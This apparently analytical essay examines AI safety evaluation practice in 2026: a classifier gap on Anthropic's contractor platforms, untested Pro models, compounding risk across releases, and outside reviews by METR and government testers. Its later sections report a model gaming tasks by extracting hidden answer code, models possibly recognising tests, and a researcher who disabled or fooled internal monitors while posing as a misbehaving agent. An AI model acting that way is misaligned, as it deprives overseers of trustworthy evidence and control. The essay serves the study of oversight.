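Anthropic disclosed a gap of that kind in its August 2026 risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the figures. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to models without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

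A flag intended only for internal use caused the problem by switching off both the blocking and the logging. As a result, none of the affected traffic reached a reviewer, and finding the problem later required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. According to the report, many vendors had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", people seeking known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks a vendor could probably have hired such a person before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

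Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had written to the models during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

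The review is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, even though Anthropic named red-teaming as a way in for an attacker. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 transcripts could have been concerning (the 95% upper limit). These numbers exclude any harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 missed.

Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was still open. It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had been wrong about where its safeguards were running, so the correction required no new finding about what the models could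 do, and a more accurate capability test would not have revealed the mistake.

Anthropic raised the rating even though the review found no harm, because what it learned about its own controls pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Any low-risk claim that depends on those controls is therefore less certain, including claims about newer models.

An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, without classifiers that block biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

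### GPT-5.4 Pro and extra computing effort

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and far more expensive option for complex tasks. The system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outside researchers objected that OpenAI had published no safety tests of Pro, which they said was probably the best model in the world for several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research.

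The researchers discovered the practice by accident. One of them meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking but spent $6,000 running it on GPT-5.2 Pro, and the scores were surprisingly high. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card of its own either, so the researchers couldn't compare the scores with OpenAI's own results. They estimated that the model had led the field on biology tasks of this kind for at least two months.

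OpenAI's reason is that a Pro model uses the same underlying model as the ordinary version. The Pro version appears to add software that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines or selects the results. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 system card, it called the results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and said that it had not rerun the tests. The researchers learned of these statements after publishing their criticism. They corrected the criticism but kept their recommendation that independent teams quickly test such releases.

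The argument has some merit. If a model is safe whatever software people build around it, it is also safe with OpenAI's own software. Users can also roughly imitate the Pro version by collecting many answers from the ordinary model and asking a model to choose the best.

But this works only if the tests gave the ordinary model a comparable amount of computing effort. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time. With eight independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the success rate is 83% (1 − 0.8⁸). A developer that tested only single attempts would have measured 20%. The difference is smaller when the system can't tell which answer is right, as with many questions about laboratory work.

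In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the Pro version's capabilities separately, because extra computing can improve performance and GPT-5 Thinking was near the High threshold. This is a sensible rule, but outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied it to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI could have explained in a paragraph that if a developer already treats the ordinary model as High and gives both versions the same safeguards, extra computing matters for the classification only if it could bring the model to Critical.

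Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, had made a similar complaint about o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that OpenAI should say so openly if it skips a full assessment. The critics of GPT-5.4 Pro thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers covered it too, but they objected to the precedent and the missing information. The system card for the next model, GPT-5.5, did describe how OpenAI had evaluated the Pro version.

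### Conclusions carried over to later models

Updates raise the same problem, and the underlying model may change as well. OpenAI often publishes an addendum that reports new tests and refers to an earlier system card for the rest. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), for example, says that OpenAI's safety measures are "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card.

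GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and cheap model, came out in October 2026 with OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested Terra on disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), health questions and hallucinations. It also tested whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had held back a month earlier, had become less honest with users.

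The reasoning behind such an addendum is that if Astra is acceptable with its safeguards, a less capable model with the same safeguards should be too. This may be true of dangerous capabilities, but not necessarily of behaviour, because a smaller model can be easier to trick or less honest. The smaller model therefore needs new behavioural tests.

OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, however, that Terra performs on par with GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. That test doesn't measure help with attacks, but the lower price could itself raise risk, because an attacker with a fixed budget could buy ten times as many Terra tokens as Astra tokens. The number of attempts in the formula for risk could then rise even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed, and a conclusion about Astra's capabilities would not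 cover this.

Earlier in the month, on October 7, OpenAI had updated two other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers much of the same material as the Terra addendum and adds tests of jailbreaks spread over several messages, whether the models obey restrictions, and how they behave when a search tool is broken. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another addendum for Luna, dated October 29. Any conclusion from Luna's original card that OpenAI did not retest applies to the updated model only if it remained true after two updates in just over three weeks.

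Repeating every test for every update would be wasteful, and EU rules allow lighter testing of sufficiently similar models. But a developer needs evidence that the models are similar in the respect that matters. New refusal scores can show that an update still refuses harmful requests, but they reveal little about what it could help someone do once they get past the refusals.

### Models that only the company uses

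Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Anthropic said it had no plans to release its Model 2, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests. How much this matters depends partly on how much more capable it is than Mythos 5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index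 understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a broad range of skills. If so, the index is a poor guide to how capable the model is at that work.

Anthropic assessed Model 2 for misalignment in the risk report, which also describes a review process that comes before internal use. But Anthropic expects to publish risk reports only every three to six months. The August report covered the period up to July 15 and came out on August 14, so the public learned of the model after staff had started using it.

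Outsiders had little chance to check the assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. Its review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid overall but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may do better on it than on similar work it hasn't seen. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair.

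Internal use can also involve fewer protections than public use. Employees may run agents with broad access, and some tests require a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI has also begun to report on internal deployment, which has a separate section in its GPT-6.2 system card.

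Even a thorough test before internal use could become outdated without any update to the model. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model can start with largely benign motivations and develop widespread dangerous ones while in use. The post calls this the most plausible route to consistently hostile AI in the near future. For instance, agents that keep notes between tasks may start work with text that no tester saw. According to the post, Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview is reasonably good on this problem, while other companies' reports don't address it substantively.

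### What monitoring after release can correct

Monitoring a deployed model provides evidence that no pre-deployment test can, because it covers real users of the real system. It can show how many people attempt something harmful, which a capability test can't measure. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These estimates of uplift are based on actual attackers, but they lack a control group and include only attackers whom Anthropic caught.

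A developer can use what it finds to block accounts, retrain a classifier or withdraw a model. It can also turn failures into new tests. For example, OpenAI's October update for Sol and Luna includes a hallucination test based on cases that users had flagged. Staff can do some of this before a public release. Mowshowitz, who doubts much of Anthropic's case on misalignment, thinks a pilot period of internal use is valuable if the company monitors it properly.

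Monitoring works poorly for harm that is rare and irreversible. If someone has obtained dangerous instructions, they still have them after the developer closes their account, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see most of its use. Monitoring also has to cover the relevant traffic. Anthropic could search its contractors' conversations after eleven months only because it still had the raw transcripts. By then, anyone who had got dangerous help could have been using it for most of a year.

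## How small increases add up over successive releases

Monitoring can correct one release at a time, but developers bring out new models every few weeks or months. Anthropic alone launched at least six models or pairs of models between April and November 2026. If a developer compares each model only with the last, every comparison can pass while the total risk keeps growing. (Alaga and Chen had the same worry about comparing new models with whatever is already on the market.)

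In a hypothetical example, a developer accepts a new model if it is no more than 15% riskier than the one before. The developer starts with a model whose risk is set at 100, then releases twelve more, each 10% riskier than its predecessor.

| Release | Risk | Reported increase over the previous model | Reported increase over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
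| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 95% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 9 | 236 | 10% | 136% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |
| 11 | 285 | 10% | 185% |
| 12 | 314 | 10% | 214% |

If each model is compared with its predecessor, all twelve pass, because each 10% increase in risk is within the 15% limit. The twelfth model is still about 3.1 times as risky as the starting model (1.1¹² ≈ 3.14). If every model were compared with the starting model instead, the second would fail, since it is 21% riskier. The predecessor comparison would also have allowed twelve increases of 15%, which multiply the risk by about 5.4.

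A margin in absolute terms only slows this down. If no model may add more than m to the risk of the last one, then

R₁₂ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₂ − R₁₁) ≤ 12m

and the permitted total grows in a straight line instead of compounding.

Small steps are much harder to detect than their sum. Suppose the starting model fails 10% of a set of safety prompts, and the failure rate grows by a tenth with each release. The developer needs about 14,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 10% to 11%. It needs only about 50 per model to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the starting model and the twelfth release after it, which fails 31% of the time. A developer with 500 prompts would usually find no significant difference at any given step, but could easily detect the total increase by comparing the first and last models.

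### Drug trials and medical devices

Statisticians call the same problem in medicine "biocreep". A drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is slightly worse than the existing treatment, and it may then become the treatment the next drug is tested against. If the original drug cures 80% of patients and each new drug can be up to 10 percentage points worse than the last, the third new drug could cure only 50%. If a placebo also cures 50%, that drug would be no better than a placebo.

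There is little sign that this happens often in clinical trials. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated chains of trials and found biocreep rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010) pooled 170 real trials in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*. The typical trial's margin allowed a 31% higher risk of a bad outcome, but on average the new treatments did about as well as the old ones (relative risk 0.994, 95% interval 0.978 to 1.010). Soonawala and colleagues warned that unpublished failures could have made the new treatments look better than they were, and their study measured single steps rather than whole chains of trials.

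Medical devices are a worse precedent. Under the 510(k) route, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device may have qualified in the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to products sold before the route began in 1976. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its ancestors included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. When DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, about 93,000 people had received one, and about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years.

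Ardaugh and colleagues chose this hip because it had failed, so the case doesn't show how often such chains go wrong. But in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine found a general weakness in this clearance route. It concluded that clearance did not amount to a finding that a device was safe or effective, and recommended replacing the route.

The FDA has also worried about the opposite problem, comparison devices that are too old. In 2018 it reported that nearly 20% of clearances relied on a device more than ten years old, and it encouraged makers to choose newer ones, which are more likely to have modern safety features. Whether a moving reference raises or lowers the standard depends on whether products are getting safer or riskier.

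For AI's dangerous capabilities, the second case is more likely. Drug companies have no reason to make each drug slightly worse, which may be why biocreep is rare. But AI developers deliberately make each model more capable, and much of what helps a biologist or a security engineer also helps an attacker. The drug parallel therefore probably understates the danger from capabilities. It fits misaligned behaviour better, because developers try to reduce that with each release.

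Drug trials also have a fixed reference point, the placebo, that AI evaluations lack. Regulators often expect a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's known advantage over a placebo. Nobody has run a comparable trial for catastrophic risk from AI. Drug trials also count cures or deaths, while AI evaluations measure proxies, whose connection to harm can change between releases.

Medicine also has better follow-up. Surgeons see hip implants fail, registries count the failures, and the maker can recall the product. An AI catastrophe may happen without earlier failures to warn of it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The comparison with medical devices is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, whereas replacing an implant requires surgery.

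### Anthropic's risk reports and the trigger between them

Anthropic's policy combines comparisons between models with a periodic look at the total. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each one covers all its public models, and some internal ones, and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. (It has to do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than those models.)

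Each newly analysed model becomes the baseline for this trigger. Suppose "significantly" means at least 5 points on a capability index, and the last risk report covered a model that scores 100. If the next three models score 104, 108 and 112, and Anthropic analyses each in its system card, each is only 4 points above the previous one. The trigger never applies, even though the last model is 12 points above the one in the risk report.

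The point of comparison used to change less often. In April, the Mythos Preview system card described the trigger as applying to models significantly more capable than those in the prior risk report. The model at 108 would have met that trigger. The wording probably changed in May with version 3.3, whose changelog lists a refined approach to these updates.

Mythos Preview met the earlier test, since Anthropic called it significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, alleges that the analysis came too late. The dispute is partly about when the model counted as publicly deployed.

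In practice, the moving trigger may matter little, because Anthropic publishes a system card with every release. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it also analyses, for each threat model, how the new model affects the latest risk report. But some of these analyses are comparisons with recent models. For example, Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk by comparing it with Fable 5's. Anthropic also says it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This is reasonable for one model, but after several such models the last full trial may be badly out of date.

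The periodic reports are meant to cover what these comparisons miss. Anthropic has to assess the remaining risk for each threat model, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose where its safeguards have departed from what the previous report described. In the August report, Anthropic made such a disclosure about biological classifiers and admitted that it had rated the risk too low in February.

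The reports can still fail to show gradual growth in risk, partly because they rate it in words rather than numbers. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. In June, it rated the same risk as "low, but higher than for any previous model". A reader can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it rose by 10% or tripled, or how much more it could rise and still be rated "low".

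The reports also come out slowly compared with the models. The first two were about six months apart, and the August report covered only the period up to July 15, nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5. Mowshowitz said that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

A more basic limitation is that a report can show that the total risk is dangerous without stopping the company from adding to it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the new version dropped this commitment and introduced the reports partly to compensate. They think the reports add significant value, but they expect that if Anthropic reported unacceptable risk and justified deploying anyway, this would provoke less reaction than a pause would.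 They still prefer the new policy because they doubt that Anthropic would have kept the old commitment.

### A model below the threshold at a company above it

In November, Anthropic reached different conclusions about a single model and about the company's overall progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it wrote that the model does not meet the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what Anthropic has observed from current models.

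As Zinner points out, each model can be only a modest step beyond the last while the steps come faster and faster. Basing the decision on expectations partly answers the objection that Anthropic was waiting for proof of a doubling. But the filing doesn't specify which future models are meant or how much acceleration is expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

The filing also describes much of the evidence as lagging. On November 2, Anthropic added an admission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A lag makes small increases more dangerous. If risk grows by 10% per release and the evidence is three releases old, the true risk is a third higher than the measured risk.

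On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause interrupts the series of public releases, but it doesn't by itself stop risk from growing through models the company uses internally.

### Why the total may not grow

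The example of twelve releases assumes that every model is riskier than the last, but some releases are behind the frontier. Anthropic judged, for example, that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, which was already in use. Adding up the risks of every model a company has released can also overstate the total, because attackers may switch from old models to new ones. If an old model leads to 1.0 successful attacks a year and a new one to 1.1, and every attacker switches, the total is 1.1, not 2.1.

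Replacement works less well for open-weight models because people keep their copies of the old model. It also doesn't limit the number of attempts, so if the new model attracts twice as many attackers, the total becomes 2.2.

Safeguards can improve as fast as capabilities. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological classifiers. The goal was to match or outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding such flaws. Finding more flaws should strengthen the safeguards if Anthropic fixes them, but the company itself judged whether the system had met the goal.

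Safeguards can also loosen in small steps. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic allowed this because it supports defensive work, and still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. The change may well reduce risk overall, but a developer that makes several such exceptions needs to assess them together.

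Defenders have benefited from AI models. Anthropic (2026) says in its Public Benefit Report that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. But attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Defenders have less of an advantage in biology, where a new vaccine has to go through trials and production before it protects anyone.

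To find out which effect dominates, a developer could split the change in misuse risk from one release to the next into three factors (assuming that the severity of an attack stays the same):

change in risk = change in attempts × change in success without safeguards × change in the share of attempts that get past safeguards

Suppose each new model makes an unblocked attack 25% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, while the number of attempts stays the same. To keep the risk constant, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards has to fall by 20% with each release (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If the first model's safeguards let through 10% of attempts, the safeguards twelve releases later can let through only about 0.7%, or 7% of the original share.

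Each factor needs its own evidence. Records of blocked requests and investigations of real attacks would show whether attempts are increasing. Repeating the same trial task with each generation of models could measure success without safeguards. Red-teamers could spend the same number of hours on each release to test whether the safeguards are getting harder to beat. For cyberattacks, researchers would also need to compare how quickly defenders fix flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them.

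No developer has published a full set of these figures. Anthropic's assessments of novel weapons and misalignment suggest that increases in risk have outweighed any decreases in both areas, although it raised its misalignment rating because it had become less certain.

### Remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to report both increases shown in the table, over the last model and over a fixed baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI already use fixed dates as baselines for some biological thresholds. Keeping such a baseline usable takes effort because fewer people each year can work as they did before AI, and attackers' other tools change too.

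A baseline can also drift if its definition is loose. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's February policy set its threshold for automated research at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. The current version gives no dates and refers to the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. If that faster pace counts towards the baseline, a doubling becomes harder to reach. For example, if the earlier pace was 15 points a year on some index and the 2025 pace was 20, the threshold would rise from 30 points a year to 40.

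A cumulative risk budget would directly limit the total increase in risk. A developer that allows risk to double at most over twelve releases can permit an average increase of only 5.9% per release (1.059¹² ≈ 2). If one model increases risk by 40%, the other eleven together can add only 43%. Better safeguards would restore some of the budget. A developer with a budget would also know when to stop, but it would need numerical risk estimates rather than ratings such as "low" and "very low". A budget would also revive a problem with Anthropic's old policy. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that the burdensome consequences of reaching a threshold gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A developer close to the end of its budget would have the same incentive to underestimate the risk of its next model.

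Retesting old models shows how much of an apparent change comes from changes in the test. Suppose an old model scored 40% on a hacking test, and a new one scores 55% with ten times as much computation. If the old model scores 52% with that same amount, the new one adds 3 points, not 15. But the old model was more dangerous than its developer believed, so any later model that passed by comparison with it needs to be reassessed. Automated tests are easy to rerun if the developer keeps the old models' weights. Trials with people are far more expensive, so it makes sense to repeat them only for a few reference models.

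None of these remedies addresses the combined risk from all companies. Five developers could each stay within a reasonable risk budget and together create a risk that no one would have accepted. Anthropic's reports include an "absolute" estimate, but it assumes that every developer has models and practices similar to Anthropic's. If a rival has weaker safeguards, the real total is higher. Estimating the industry-wide risk properly would require comparable data on capabilities, failed safeguards and attempted misuse from every major developer. The result would be very uncertain, but even a rough figure could show whether the total was rising, which no company can tell from its own models alone.

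## Outside review and legal rules for comparative safety claims

Even for a single release, readers of a system card can't easily check a claim of no significant added risk, because the company making the claim holds most of the evidence. Checking the claim requires an outside reviewer, who needs several things the company controls.

An outside reviewer needs access to the model, including a version without safeguards and its written reasoning. To check a comparison, the reviewer also needs the same access to the older model. A reviewer who can switch off the new model's refusals but not the old one's will overstate how much the risk has grown. The reviewer also needs enough time to notice when a test has gone wrong and repeat it.

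Some of the evidence isn't public. In the private version of its August report, for example, Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research.

Reviewers must also be free to publish. Suppose they finish ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable, and companies block three of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees seven reviews, six of them favourable, even if every reviewer was honest.

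Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that being independent rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free model access and tokens. A company could therefore still put pressure on METR by threatening to withhold access to its model.

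### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

An outsider can run their own tests or review the developer's argument. Tests can reveal facts the developer missed, as when SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade DNA screening. They cover only the risks the tester chose to measure, however. A review of the argument can cover the whole case for release and find gaps in its logic, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case did. But the reviewer usually has to trust the developer's facts.

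A reviewer can also accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR thought the model might have recognised the tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* separated the conclusion from the argument more sharply, accepting Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence. A company that summarised either review as "METR agrees" would leave out METR's criticism of the argument, which is the more useful part.

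### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's two 2025 assessments of OpenAI models are among the clearest comparative safety claims by an outsider. In August, METR found that GPT-5 and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through automating AI research or through "rogue replication". METR defined automating AI research as making researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. In rogue replication, AI systems get and keep the resources to run independently of people. "Incremental" meant a gain in capability no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access.

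In November, METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was a low-risk incremental improvement. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This comparison is more precise than the new model's 95% interval suggests. The interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, far wider than the 25-minute difference between the models, but much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in the same way.

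Besides making the comparison, METR projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead on pessimistic assumptions. It arrived at a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, treated 20 hours as an upper bound, and judged that models at that level would still be too unreliable for either threat. Checking the projected level as well as the size of the step guards against the drift that comes from comparing each model only with its predecessor. METR also noticed a problem with its definition of "incremental". A finding that covers only small gains in capability gives no warning of a large one, so METR planned to define future forecasts by time or computing power instead.

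The conclusion depended on statements from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified and assumed to be true.

| OpenAI's assurance | What could go wrong if it were false |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | The tests would understate what the model can do |
| It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Harmless-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence that the model was trying its best |
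| It had shared any methods or tools known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's own staff could get much more out of the model than METR did |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model would have had an easier chance to tamper with the evidence |

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist made METR more confident in its GPT-5 results. This is reasonable, since a company takes a larger risk by lying to an evaluator in writing than by staying silent. But a company can also be honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was about where its biological classifiers were running.

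METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It got an early version on November 4 and a second version on November 7, which OpenAI later said was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

METR did not assess the model's alignment or whether it could help people make weapons. Its "low-risk" conclusion therefore did not cover biological risk, for which OpenAI was treating the model as High and had already switched on stronger safeguards.

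### The 2026 reviews

By June 2026, METR could no longer measure OpenAI's best model reliably. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its safeguards and could read its raw reasoning. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

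| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The strictest count is below the 20-hour bound METR had set in November and the others are far above it, although Sol came out slightly after the six-month forecast ended and METR used a newer set of tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this mainly on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The independent test therefore became more like a review of OpenAI's evidence.

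METR found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected incidents in internal use and reported them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could determine whether they had, since that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

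Under both the Codex-Max and Sol agreements, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions and had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. It also warns the public not to treat these evaluations as formal oversight.

METR's agreements with Anthropic improved during the autumn:

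| Review of Anthropic's August report | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, published October 20 | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
| Automated research, published November 5 | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether it mattered |

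In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues say they started work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR published a list of what it had to leave out. Readers can use the list to see which parts of the conclusion they have to take on trust, though they still can't check the redacted evidence.

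METR has also tried reviewing companies instead of releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

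METR thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment risk than reviews of one model at its release. Company-wide reviews cover internal models and don't have to fit into the last two weeks before a launch. They are less useful for judging whether a particular release adds risk, because the next model may come out the day after a review ends.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. An auditor needs a claim that evidence can confirm or refute, and Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims of that kind. For example, even an auditor with complete access wouldn't know what to check in a claim of "no significant added risk" until the developer named the baseline and the margin.

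### What government testers have endorsed

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release. In late 2024 the two bodies, then both called AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their reports compared each model with existing ones. For example, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and the best older model solved 35%. The difference of four challenges is too small to rule out chance. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they were not judging whether either model was safe to release.

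In 2025, both bodies attacked the safeguards around OpenAI's products. CAISI found a way to take control of a user's ChatGPT agent session by combining security flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. This work made the products safer, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

The UK institute's sabotage tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had a similarly limited purpose. The institute reported how the model behaved in its scenarios and did not endorse Anthropic's rating of the overall risk. A government body's participation in testing is not in itself an approval, so when a system card lists one among its testers, readers should ask what that body tested and what it concluded.

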